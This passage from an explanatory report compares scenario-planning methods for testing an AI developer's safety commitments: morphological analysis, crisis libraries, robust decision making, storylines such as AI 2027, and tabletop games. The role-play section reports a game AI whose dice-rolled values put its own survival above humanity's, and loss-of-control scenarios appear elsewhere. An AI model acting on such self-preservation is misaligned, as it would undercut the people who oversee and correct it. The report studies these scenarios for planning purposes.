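| **Contingent pause, rivals read correctly** | 3.25 | 3.85 |

If the developer can read its rivals correctly, the contingent pause is best in both cases. If it can't read them at all and has to choose between the other two promises, the link between the axes changes which one is better.

Let *r* be the probability that safeguards are weak if progress is fast, and also the probability that they are strong if progress is slow. The expected loss is 3 + 2*r* for the unconditional pause and 5 − 0.5*r* for public goals. The two losses are equal when *r* is 0.8.

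This partly answers the complaint that teams can't agree on probabilities. Two colleagues who put *r* at 0.55 and 0.75 should both prefer the unconditional pause. If they put it at 0.7 and 0.9, their disagreement affects which commitment they should prefer, and they should look for evidence of what happened to rivals' safeguards when models began to arrive faster.

The minimax regret rule favors the unconditional pause over public goals whatever *r* is, because the rule gives the fast/strong scenario the same weight at a probability of 0.05 as at 0.25. A developer that would find a regret of 5 unbearable might want such a rule, but one willing to accept a small chance of a bad mistake should consider the probabilities before promising to pause.

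## How do methods with more than two factors work?

The invented developer's grid left out the reliability of safety tests. Planners who want to keep such factors can use several methods, all of which take more work than a grid.

### Ruling out what cannot coexist

In morphological analysis, a team lists factors, gives each one a set of possible values, and identifies pairs of values that cannot coexist. It discards every combination that contains one of those pairs, and the remaining combinations are its candidate scenarios. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes later uses from engineering design to creative writing.

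Suppose the developer adds the reliability of tests to its two axes. Three factors with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The team decides that strong safeguards can't coexist with unreliable tests, because nobody can keep a filter working without finding out where it fails. That pair appears in two combinations, one with slow progress and one with fast, so six are left.

Someone then points out that fast progress leaves only weeks to test each model, so the team also rules out scenarios that combine fast progress with reliable tests.

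| Pace | Rivals' safeguards | Safety tests | After the first ban | After both bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Strong | Reliable | Kept | Kept |
| Slow | Strong | Unreliable | Out | Out |
| Slow | Weak | Reliable | Kept | Kept |
| Slow | Weak | Unreliable | Kept | Kept |
| Fast | Strong | Reliable | Kept | **Out** |
| Fast | Strong | Unreliable | Out | Out |
| Fast | Weak | Reliable | Kept | **Out** |
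| Fast | Weak | Unreliable | Kept | Kept |

Both fast/strong futures have disappeared, although nobody on the team said that fast progress and strong safeguards were incompatible. This affects the choice of promise because public goals had their regret of 5 in fast/strong. If unreliable tests pass every safeguard, the promises don't differ in the two surviving futures with unreliable tests. In the other two, the unconditional pause and public goals tie, each with a worst regret of 1. The team should therefore check whether it banned each pair because it was impossible or only because it was unlikely.

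Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes three kinds of reason for banning a pair. The pair can be a contradiction in terms, as in a Swedish study of bomb shelters, where building only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. It can conflict with what people know about the world, as preventing earthquakes does. Or the team can think the combination would be unwise or wrong. An AI developer could use this last reason when combining its own commitments, but not when describing its rivals, who may well do things it considers wrong.

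Ritchey also explains why the team judges pairs of values instead of whole combinations. With *N* factors of *v* values each, there are *v*ᴺ combinations but only ½*N*(*N* − 1)*v*² pairs. Nine factors with four values each have 262,144 combinations and 576 pairs. For a small problem, the saving is trivial. The developer's six original factors have 64 combinations and 60 pairs, so the team might as well read through all the combinations.

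### Norway's missing scenarios

*Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, by Johansen, describes how a small group of experts developed scenarios for Norway's military, which wanted to cover every external threat to the country. The group chose four factors: who the actor is, what it wants, what method it uses and what means it has. These had 4, 4, 8 and 6 possible values, which gave 768 combinations and 176 pairs of values to judge. Only 12 combinations survived, and the group sorted them into six classes, from a strategic attack to routine foreign military exercises.

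The group banned the pair in which a state takes control of all of Norway, because it thought that only Russia might have a reason to try and that Russia lacked the forces. It also assumed that overthrowing the government would require controlling the whole territory, so it ruled out every scenario with regime change. Those make up 192 of the 768 scenarios, though other bans would have removed many of them anyway. The assumption is questionable, since a foreign state might topple a government through a coup without occupying the country.

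A reader can make that objection because Johansen published the table of banned pairs. He counts this audit trail among the method's main advantages and recommends testing how the result changes when some judgments change. A workshop that voted for two axes would usually have no comparable record of the futures it excluded.

### Fifteen million combinations

Katzke, writing for Convergence Analysis, estimates that people can work through combinations of at most about four to six factors by hand. He describes a study of EU competition law in which Hua and Belfield had 486 combinations of AI futures, so they examined each factor separately. This made the work manageable but missed the effects of combining factors. For example, someone might generally prefer powerful AI to arrive later, but prefer it sooner if making it safe turned out to be easy.

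Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a computer to handle 14 factors, such as the speed of AI progress, the region that leads and the strength of international governance. They count 47 possible values for these factors and 15,116,544 combinations, although their calculation of the combinations uses only 46 values. To reduce the combinations to a few scenarios, they surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and others with varying expertise, and received 42 completed surveys on the impact of each value and 79 on its likelihood.

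They then averaged the scores for each pair of values. For example, human-level general AI had an impact of 0.74 and a competitive race to develop it had 0.50, so the pair scored about 0.6. After removing pairs they considered redundant or inconsistent, they had 1,120 left. They sorted these with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar numbers into groups. The user decides how many groups there will be, and they settled on four:

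| Scenario | When advanced AI arrives | Who leads | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Balancing Act** | In more than 40 years | An individual or small group in the US or Europe | Countries turn inward, and AI stays fairly weak. |
| **Accelerating Change** | In 20 to 40 years | Large Western companies | AI changes society faster than institutions can adapt. |
| **Shadow Intelligent Networks** | In 20 to 40 years | The West | Many limited AI systems become powerful by working together. |
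| **Emergence** | Within 20 years | A country in East or South Asia | An arms race ends in a sudden jump in capability. |

The computer grouped pairs by their average scores and never compared the 15 million combinations. An average can't show whether two values are compatible, because two developments that each seem likely will get a high average even if one would prevent the other. The scores also aren't probabilities, since only one of the three arrival times can be true, but their likelihood scores of 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43 add up to 1.51.

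Katzke objects that the four scenarios describe clusters of expert forecasts, so they are only as reliable as those forecasts. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge the poor record of such forecasts and say they aimed to outline the range of plausible futures, not to predict one. That is a fair reply, but it means the scenarios should be judged by how much of that range they cover, and they leave a large gap. The only scenario in which advanced AI arrives within 20 years has an Asian country in the lead, even though Western leadership had the highest likelihood score of all the values, 0.78.

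By 2026, US companies were in the lead, and Anthropic had declared its automated-research threshold met. None of the four scenarios combined early arrival with a Western leader, so a developer that had prepared only for those four would not have prepared for that combination. The full set of combinations included many such futures, but reducing it to four scenarios removed them.

### A library of crises

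Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, ask what a government should be able to do in a crisis, and rate each possible response against a library of scenarios instead of reducing the scenarios to a handful. Defense planners already work this way. One reason is that preparations for the most likely crisis may not suit the one that happens. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for spread by people without symptoms, which was central to COVID-19.

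A list of scenarios can also be lopsided. In an earlier US set, 12 of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the list of responses that planners drew from them. To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues chose three two-valued axes for each of four classes of threat:

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control over AI** | Few or many have the AI | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or hasn't begun improving itself |
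| **Concentration of power** | Intended or unintended | Authorized or unauthorized use | AI acts alone or a person approves |
| **Biological threats** | Intended or unintended | Authorized or unauthorized use | Few or many have the AI |
| **Cyberattacks** | Intended or unintended | Few or many have the AI | AI acts alone or a person approves |

Three axes give eight combinations in each of the four classes, so there should be 32 scenarios, but Mengesha and colleagues refer to 28 in one place and 29 in another. When several stories fitted the same combination, they chose a more severe one.

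For each response and scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions: Is the response applicable? Could a competent government carry it out without special preparation? Is it necessary, meaning that nothing could replace it? The rater then scores its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Because the ratings stay separate, a government can apply different decision rules to them without collecting new ratings.

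The invented developer could rate one of its own responses in the same way. Suppose it can cut off all access to a released model within an hour, and that it might face either of two crises, neither of which threatens human survival. If criminals are using the model through the developer's website, cutting off access is necessary and very effective (3), with moderate side effects (2) because hospitals lose access too. If thieves are running a stolen copy on their own computers, cutting off access does almost nothing (1).

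| Decision rule | What the response must satisfy | Criminals use the website | Thieves run a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No-regret** | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of at most 2 | Passes | Fails |
| **Decisive-only** | Effectiveness of 3, side effects of at most 2 | Passes | Fails |
| **Do-no-harm** | Effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of 1 | Fails | Fails |
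| **Load-bearing** | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | Passes | Fails |
| **Worst-case** | The same as load-bearing, in a scenario that threatens human survival | Fails | Fails |

"No-regret" here means a response helps without backfiring, and is unrelated to regret in the earlier tables. A response's final score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

In the pilot, two kinds of coordination, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. The main exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilizing institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios. Restricting the use of deployed models passed it in 32%, the highest share for any response. Coordination seems to help in many crises without resolving them, while containment measures such as these restrictions matter in fewer crises but can change how they end.

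Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules give similar rankings, a government could start preparing before it agrees on how much risk to accept. But the rankings will agree to some extent because the rules overlap. Any response that passes decisive-only or do-no-harm in a scenario also passes no-regret there, and any that passes worst-case also passes load-bearing.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated responses were both necessary and at least partly effective, so a government missing just one of them might fail. Gradual preparation would therefore look more useful than it is. For example, a developer with fast shutdown and good monitoring but no way to recover stolen weights may have most of the items on its list and still be unable to stop the crisis.

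These results are provisional. The team rated only 13 of its 65 responses, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. The table also gives every scenario equal weight, so the results depend on which scenarios are included, not on how likely each one is. Rating all 65 responses for 28 scenarios would require each rater to fill 1,820 cells, with up to five ratings in each. The team also tried using language models as raters, and says that anyone relying on them should first check them against experts. This check would be even more necessary if an AI developer used its own model to rate its own commitments.

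A developer would have to change more than the list of responses. A government can order a data center to shut down, but a company can only ask, so the developer's version should record which steps depend on someone else's legal powers. It would also need to score how much each response would hurt the company, and to include some futures without a crisis. Every scenario in the library is a disaster, so a promise that did a lot of harm in ordinary times, for instance by driving away all the careful customers, could still score well.

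Finally, the ratings show which responses to have ready but not when to use them. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately left out triggers, but a promise to pause needs them.

### Searching for the futures where a plan fails

Robust decision making starts with a plan and uses a computer simulation to look for the conditions that would defeat it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with using models to describe a single best-estimate future. Planners use it for water supplies, energy and coastal protection, according to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025). The part that finds the failure conditions is called scenario discovery. The whole process goes roughly like this:

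1. Choose a plan and define what would count as failure.
2. List the uncertain factors and give each a range of values. The team doesn't have to say how likely any value is.
3. Build a model that takes the plan and one value for each factor, and calculates the outcome.
4. Run the model for many different combinations of values, often thousands.
5. Mark the runs in which the plan failed.
6. Search for a short description that covers most of the failures and few of the successes.
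7. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and run everything again.

The invented developer can do a small version by hand. It tests the promise of an unconditional pause, and counts it as a failure if the developer is more than one model generation behind a careless rival after 18 months. The rival produces a generation every *g* months. The developer needs *b* months to build safeguards for each generation and won't go on to the next until they are ready, so each of its generations takes *g* or *b* months, whichever is longer. If *b* is longer, the developer will be 18/*g* − 18/*b* generations behind.

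| Generations behind after 18 months | *b* = 2 | *b* = 4 | *b* = 6 | *b* = 8 | *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***g* = 3** | 0 | **1.5** | **3** | **3.75** | **4.2** |
| ***g* = 6** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | **1.2** |
| ***g* = 9** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ***g* = 12** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table covers 20 futures with a careless rival. In another 20, every rival is careful and waits for its own safeguards, so the developer assumes it doesn't fall behind. Of these 40 futures, the promise fails in the 5 shown in bold. The team picked the values without considering how likely they were, so the promise doesn't necessarily have a 12.5% chance of failing.

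Scenario discovery would now remove groups of futures to raise the proportion of failures among those left. Removing the futures with only careful rivals leaves 5 failures among 20 futures. Then removing those with nine-month and twelve-month paces leaves 5 in 10, and removing those with two-month safeguards leaves 5 in 8. If the team also removes those with the six-month pace, all four remaining futures are failures, but one of the five failures has been removed too.

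Planners describe this trade-off in terms of coverage, the share of all failures that the description includes, and density, the share of the included futures that are failures. The description "a careless rival, a pace of six months or less, and safeguards that take at least four months" has 100% coverage and 62.5% density. Limiting it to a three-month pace reduces coverage to 80% and raises density to 100%. The looser description makes a better early warning, and the stricter one gives better grounds for changing a promise.

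In the original grid, pausing alone in fast/weak had a single loss of 8. In this model, the same promise never fails if the developer can build its safeguards in two months, even at the fastest pace. The developer can therefore start work on each set of safeguards two months earlier, which takes two months off every value of *b* and reduces the number of failures from five to three. All three have a careless rival, a three-month pace and safeguards that take at least six months to build. The developer's own building time is now a more useful signpost, because the developer can measure it without information from inside another company.

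### The model that an AI developer lacks

The example works because its definition of failure is narrow. Falling behind a rival matters for safety only if it leads to more harm, and the model says nothing about harm. A serious version would need to calculate at least four things:

- How the pace of progress depends on computing power, researchers and AI that does research
- How long safeguards take to build, and how often they fail once attackers start trying
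- How rivals and governments respond when one company pauses
- How much harm follows when someone releases a poorly protected model

The developer may have reasonable data on its own safeguards, but it has almost none on how rivals would respond to a long pause. Running a simulation ten thousand times doesn't help if every run is based on the same wrong assumption about rivals.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes comprehensive AI risk modeling as "still in its infancy", with researchers often building scenarios and calculating risks separately. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 LessWrong post, points to existing software for this type of analysis, the EMA Workbench, but the post's author had not seen anyone do such computational modeling for AI governance. Another LessWrong post, *Model based policy analysis under deep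 uncertainty*, argues that traditional models are ill-suited to disputed political problems and recommends simulating whole systems in which people and technology interact.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* offers a partial answer for cases where nobody knows which model is right. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each model but keeps the different model structures separate, then applies minimax regret. A developer could build one model in which rivals ignore a pause, another in which they join it and a third in which they speed up to take advantage. It would need probabilities for details such as building times, but not for how rivals would respond, which is where its experts disagree most.

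### What the extra factors cost

The following comparison is a judgment based on these cases, not the result of a direct test.

| Method | Cost | Transparency | Coverage | Ease of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-axis grid** | Half a day for the workshop, then time to write the stories | Easy to follow, but leaves little record of what the team rejected | Two factors, usually at their extremes | Very good |
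| **Morphological analysis** | Dozens to hundreds of judgments about pairs | Very good if the team publishes its reasons for each ban | Every combination of the listed values | Poor until someone groups the survivors |
| **Rated scenario library** | Thousands of ratings for a full version | Good, since anyone can apply a different rule to the ratings | Broad within the chosen threats, but only crises | Poor for the scenarios, good for the final ranking |
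| **Robust decision making** | Specialists and a credible model | Open to people who can read the model, but hard for others to check | Thousands of futures, all built on the same model or models | Good if the failure conditions are short |

Methods with more than two factors are still limited by how many scenarios people can remember. Johansen cites the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden's advice that decision-makers can handle four scenarios at most, but ends up with six classes himself. Kilian and colleagues reduced millions of combinations to four. A company's leaders may therefore see about as many scenarios as a grid would have given them, so the benefit of the larger method depends on how the combinations were reduced. Johansen's readers can find out why regime change is missing, but readers of the AI study can't trace the absence of an early Western lead to any judgment that it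 was impossible.

None of the methods can find a factor that nobody thought of. Johansen admits he can't be certain his combinations cover every threat. All 15,116,544 combinations come from 14 factors that three people chose, so the large number doesn't mean they are close to complete.

The hypothetical developer can't spend a year modeling the whole industry for a promise about the next 18 months. It can discuss all eight combinations in an afternoon, keep the small simulation of the pause, and replace the guesses about how long safeguards take to build with its own records. If those records show that safeguards usually take eight months, starting two months earlier won't be enough at a three-month pace, and the company should find that out before it makes the promise.

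## What do detailed storylines and role-play exercises add?

A storyline follows a single future in detail, with dates, so its author has to explain how each event leads to the next. Grids and computer searches compare a promise across many futures but describe each future only briefly.

### Writing a story in which the proposal works

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends using storylines to test policy proposals. The paper comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Anyone with a proposal is asked to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. While writing, the writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests given what the others are doing.

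If an author can't write such a story, that is a serious warning sign for the proposal, but writing one doesn't prove that the proposal is good. The AI Futures Project describes six weaknesses that the exercise can expose. The last column below gives invented examples of them in safety commitments.

| Weakness | The AI Futures Project's example | A developer's version |
|---|---|---|
| **Applause lights** | Calling for "democratic, multinational" AI development without describing how it would work | "We put safety first", with no action that would break the promise |
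| **Bad analogies** | Retraining displaced workers, when AI may also learn the jobs they retrain for | Planning to recall a dangerous model like a faulty car, when thieves may have copied its weights |
| **Unexplored consequences** | Beating China to advanced AI, with no plan for using the lead | A pause with no plan for using the time |
| **Optimistic assumptions** | An AI treaty that no country tries to escape | Rivals that stay careful after the developer stops |
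| **Inconsistencies** | A treaty that relies on technology nobody has built | A promise that relies on audits nobody has arranged |
| **Missing what matters** | Legal liability, when the main danger is a company racing ahead with AI it may not control | Limits on public releases, when the riskiest models are in internal use |

The treaty example comes from a story the group was writing, in which the US and China agreed to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers. The group noticed that each country would need a way to check on the other, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. It added, earlier in the story, a crash program to develop verification technology, and it also changed its real policy priorities. The group could easily have missed this problem with a grid, because "international agreement" would have been just one end of an axis.

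The liability example is more open to dispute. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI can reply that courts could still punish a careless company. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and also that liability might be a useful part of a larger package. For small measures like this, it suggests asking how much the scenario's writer had to change the expected story before the measure made a difference. A promise to pause while holding a clear lead might do badly on that test if leads are as short as Amodei thinks.

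One reader objected that the equilibrium test fails when leaders act on ego or whim. The AI Futures Project allows for actors who misjudge their interests, but wants the writer to explain why they do. That seems right for companies too. A chief executive may keep an expensive promise out of conviction, but if the story depends on this, the writer should state it, because the next chief executive may not share that conviction.

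The group also admits several drawbacks. A storyline doesn't show which parts its author is confident about or which details the argument depends on, so readers may argue about trivia. It takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writing one can also make the author feel more certain even though some steps remain vague.

The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring, or becoming too attached to one path. Even an expert's best guess about AI may be improbable. It proposes looking for policies that would also work in other plausible worlds, and writing more stories with different starting points. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, for instance, begins with a four-way race in early 2027 and takes 20 to 40 minutes to read. Ten stories of that length would take roughly three to seven hours, and few executives would finish them.

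### Starting from today's world

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky proposed nearcasting, a simpler way to be specific. It means asking what people should do about extremely powerful AI if it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He noted that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI ranged from about 1% to 99%, partly because people made different assumptions about when and how such AI would arrive. Holding the rest of the world fixed makes their remaining disagreements easier to find.

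Karnofsky's main example was a fictional company called Magma, which expected to build such an AI within a year and had between six months and two years before anyone else was likely to deploy one. He asked how Magma should use that time. Real developers face a similar question, and Magma's answer can't depend on a treaty or safety method that doesn't exist yet.

The assumption suits some factors better than others. Over the invented developer's 18 months, the supply of chips may change little, but rivals' safeguards could change completely. A nearcast also goes out of date. A developer whose nearest rival is three months behind can't copy a plan that assumes Magma has a lead of at least six months, so it would need to redo the plan using its own lead.

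### How the AI Futures Project writes a storyline

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up its research until the systems surpass people at everything. The authors wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

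AI 2027 has two endings. Its authors say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome when they wrote the first, the "race" ending, which goes terribly for humanity. They then wrote a "slowdown" branch from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. The race ending is therefore evidence of where they thought events would lead, while the slowdown ending is evidence that they could find a plausible way to a better result.

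Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues supported the story with separate research on questions such as when AI would automate research and what goals AI systems might have. More than 100 people gave feedback. The story also drew on role-play exercises. The team reports about 25 of these on the main page, and "more than a dozen" involving hundreds of people on the page about the team.

AI 2027 relies heavily on existing trends for its 2025 and 2026 forecasts. It is much less certain about 2027, when AI begins to accelerate its own development. Over that year, the scenario's fictional AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at every task. The scenario treats a pace up to about five times faster or slower as plausible, so this progress could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. A developer that needed six months to build safeguards could be ready in good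 time if it took five years, but far too late if it took ten weeks.

*AI 2027* is a forecast as well as a storyline, because it aims to be accurate and checkable. How accurate its predictions have been is a separate question from whether the method helps planners. Inference Magazine's review recommends reading it both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to persuade. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material to make it more engaging, so a planner should check whether a memorable scene matters to the argument.

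*Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes a less demanding format, a workshop where participants, some of whom worked in industry, each wrote a five-stage story ending in AI far beyond human ability. They then revised the stories in groups of three. They also discussed how their own forecasts would change if someone else's story came true up to a certain stage. A developer could ask the same question to find signposts.

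The AI Futures Project published its next large storyline, *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, in July 2026. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the US and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposed agreement as a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries advance slowly and openly.

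The story accounts for cheating. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Alexander, the team estimated that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. It then assumed that a government would secretly use the other 1.5% to build dangerous military AI, and calculated that this would take more than a decade. The plan therefore has to achieve its aims before then. The verification technology would take one to two years to prepare, which is at least two-thirds of the invented developer's 18 months.

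But *AI 2040* exempts the US from the equilibrium test. Other countries follow their incentives, while the US makes wise choices because the story requires them. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to win China over, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are also the ones Washington would be most likely to reject.

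It makes sense to assume that the person receiving advice will follow it. A president can propose a treaty but can't choose how Congress will react. Likewise, a developer can assume in its story that its leaders intend to keep their promise, but it shouldn't assume that investors will be happy about it.

### Giving each actor a player

An author who decides what every character does may not test a favorite plan hard enough. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the companies, governments and sometimes AI systems, and a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. The AI Futures Project likes these exercises because each player pursues their own character's goals, so the story is roughly in equilibrium.

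Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, took part in a role-play exercise based on *AI 2027*. About a dozen people played roles that included a US president and one person representing everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that he played the AI, and that a dice roll determined its values. His character would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil.

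A dice roll determined the AI's values, so the game could show how people might respond to an AI whose values they don't know, but not how likely a real AI is to have bad ones. Adler also pointed out that a real superintelligence would plan better than he could, so a safeguard that defeats a human player might still fail against it.

Other exercises focus on a single decision. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, participants act as senior US national security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. A company could run a similar exercise with its board, presenting an alarming test result and asking whether to stop training.

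The most detailed published study, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. The game began as unstructured role-play in 2017. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years, and in it a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects. No team knows what the others are choosing, and some actions stay secret afterwards. The facilitator works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

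Four of the 43 games were for AI companies. The study doesn't name the companies or report those games separately, so it can't show whether developers' staff play differently from the students, insurers and think-tank researchers in other games. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance.

In almost every game, at least one team championed safety. But no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced kind of AI because of an imminent safety concern, and the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost all games. Companies urged others to take safety seriously and then cut corners themselves near the end. Theft of model weights or research secrets was common. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement.

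Games often went better when players paused before anyone had built the most advanced AI. Developers probably find it easier to hold off building a system than to leave a finished one unused while rivals catch up. If so, a developer's promise to delay should take effect before training starts, when the developer has less to lose by keeping it.

I wouldn't use these results to estimate how often real companies would break their promises. The rules gave teams victory conditions and secret moves, which encouraged them to deceive each other. The three facilitators whose experience the study reports also helped design the game, ruled on its outcomes and co-wrote the paper. They filled in documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Anthropic's training delay in 2026 is a real case of a developer waiting, although the company wasn't holding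 back a finished system like those in the game.

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has suggested using simulations to find gaps in plans and to see how leaders work under pressure, but warned that the exercises take a lot of time from people in important jobs. It also considered a project to get AI companies to plan for crises, such as discovering that a model they had released was dangerous. It favored a different version of the project, partly because it thought AI companies would be difficult to influence.

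### One promise, month by month

The invented developer can now apply scenario scrutiny to its contingent pause, a promise to delay if its own safeguards aren't ready and every close rival's safeguards are strong. The team sets its story in the fast/strong scenario, where a delay should do the most good. The developer's two close rivals, Birch and Cedar, are both careful. An outside audit takes four months, and new models arrive every three months.

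| 2027 | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| **January** | The developer publishes its promise. Birch and Cedar agree to audits. | Everyone |
| **March** | Both rivals finish new models, and the audits begin. | The rivals and the auditors |
| **April** | The developer's safety team finds that the filters for its next model will be two months late. | The safety team, and a week later the executives |
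| **May** | The executives ask whether their rivals' safeguards are strong. The auditors can't say yet, so training continues. | The executives and the auditors |
| **June** | Both rivals finish another generation of models. | Only the rivals |
| **July** | The auditors report that the March models are well protected. The developer's lawyers reply that the report doesn't cover the newer ones, and the developer releases its model without the filters. | Everyone knows about the March models, but only the rivals know how well they protect the June ones |

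Nobody in this story lies or breaks a promise. Both rivals are careful throughout, but the developer never pauses.

Audits are slow compared with the release of new models. At the slow pace of one generation a year, a four-month audit would cover a rival's newest model for eight months out of twelve. If two rivals' release dates were six months apart, both audits would be current for only four months out of twelve. At the fast pace, the next generation would come out a month before the audit was finished.

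If the developer in this story insists on current evidence, it is certain to misread its rivals (*q* = 1). Its regret is then 5, the same as if it had never promised to pause. Audits work better when progress is slow, but the regret from a mistake is only 1 in that case.

The team next looks at incentives. Birch would like the developer to pause, because the promise doesn't require Birch to do the same. Birch therefore has a reason to prepare carefully for the audit and relax afterwards. The developer's executives would lose money from a pause, so they have a reason to call any audit out of date.

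The team rewrites the promise so that auditors will work inside each company permanently, as Amodei has proposed for evaluators, and report any weakening of safeguards within a week. Until they report one, the developer will treat a rival that passed its last audit as careful. Someone outside the company will decide before each training run whether the conditions hold.

In the new version of the story, the auditors start early enough to report in March. When the safety team announces in April that the filters will be late, the developer delays the next training run by two months. It loses some customers to Birch, but Birch protects its models well, so this does little harm. The developer then releases its model with working filters, so the promise passes the test, at least in this future.

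Then someone asks what would happen if Cedar fired its safety team halfway through the delay. The auditors would report it within a week, and the developer could resume training when its filters were only a few weeks from completion. The promise should therefore state whether the developer must finish a delay it has begun.

Before adopting the new wording, the team should write a story for each of the other three scenarios. Permanent auditors can only inspect companies that let them in. In the fast/weak scenario, the careless rival might be a new company that refuses to admit them, and the promise doesn't yet cover a rival that has never been audited.

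## Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Scenario planning can change what people recommend, but there is little evidence that it leads to better decisions. Most researchers have measured people's judgments soon after an exercise, such as their confidence or their preference for flexible options. Hardly any have tracked how the decisions turned out.

There is little evidence on whether scenario planning improves decisions, even though the method is popular. By 1981, 38% of the companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US firms, reported using it. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found three experiments on whether it influences managers' judgment, all with students.

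### Does it make people less sure of themselves?

Supporters often recommend scenario planning as a cure for overconfidence. Two of the student experiments tested this and got opposite results. In both, students gave a best estimate of some future number and a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a wider range meaning less confidence.

In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 experiment, MBA students estimated ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market share for a business issue of their choice. The ranges widened after the students used scenarios. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population 50 years ahead. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group who had read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ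 because Schoemaker had no control group, or because his students knew more about their topics. Without a control group, we can't tell whether his students would have widened their ranges anyway when asked a second time.

Phadnis and colleagues then ran their own studies with professionals, at three one-day workshops for US transport agencies. The agencies had chosen the participants for their knowledge and wanted their advice on real investments, such as roads and ports, for the next 30 years. The researchers had made four scenarios with a two-axis grid. A few days before the workshop, each expert recommended for or against every investment and stated how confident they were. At the workshop, the experts worked on one scenario in the morning and heard in the afternoon how the investments had fared in the others. They answered the same questions again after each half.

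At a state transport department, 55% of the 343 judgments had changed by the end of the day, but 46% were "highly certain" both before and after. At an ocean port, about 70% of the 285 judgments changed, while average confidence rose from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is complete certainty. Experts became surer of some recommendations and less sure of others, so overall confidence barely changed.

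These studies had no control group either, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. Some of the experts would probably have changed a few answers within a week without seeing a scenario. But the changes at the port tended to match the scenario each expert saw. Of all the judgments that had changed after the morning session, 47% had become more favorable and 53% less favorable. For investments that were useful in the expert's scenario, 63% of the changed judgments had become more favorable, and for those that were wasteful, 69% had become less favorable. This pattern is a little less impressive than it looks, because the same experts' votes decided which investments counted as useful or wasteful.

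A single scenario can lead experts to favour whatever suits that future. Brookings (2020) warns that this anchoring is more likely when planners rely on only one scenario. If a developer's staff have all read the same scenario, the developer should expect their opinions of its safety commitments to shift to fit that scenario, whether or not it is a good guide to the future.

The most confident experts were the hardest to influence. At the state department, experts changed only 36% of the judgments they had made with the highest confidence, but almost 70% of the rest. The scale may partly explain this, since an expert who already supports an investment with full confidence can't become more favorable. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes a morning of scenario planning will change the mind of an executive who is certain about the future.

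### Flexible and robust choices

The third workshop, at a federal transport agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible was to go ahead with specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money for that type of infrastructure.

| Strategy | Share choosing it before | Share choosing it after |
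|---|---|---|
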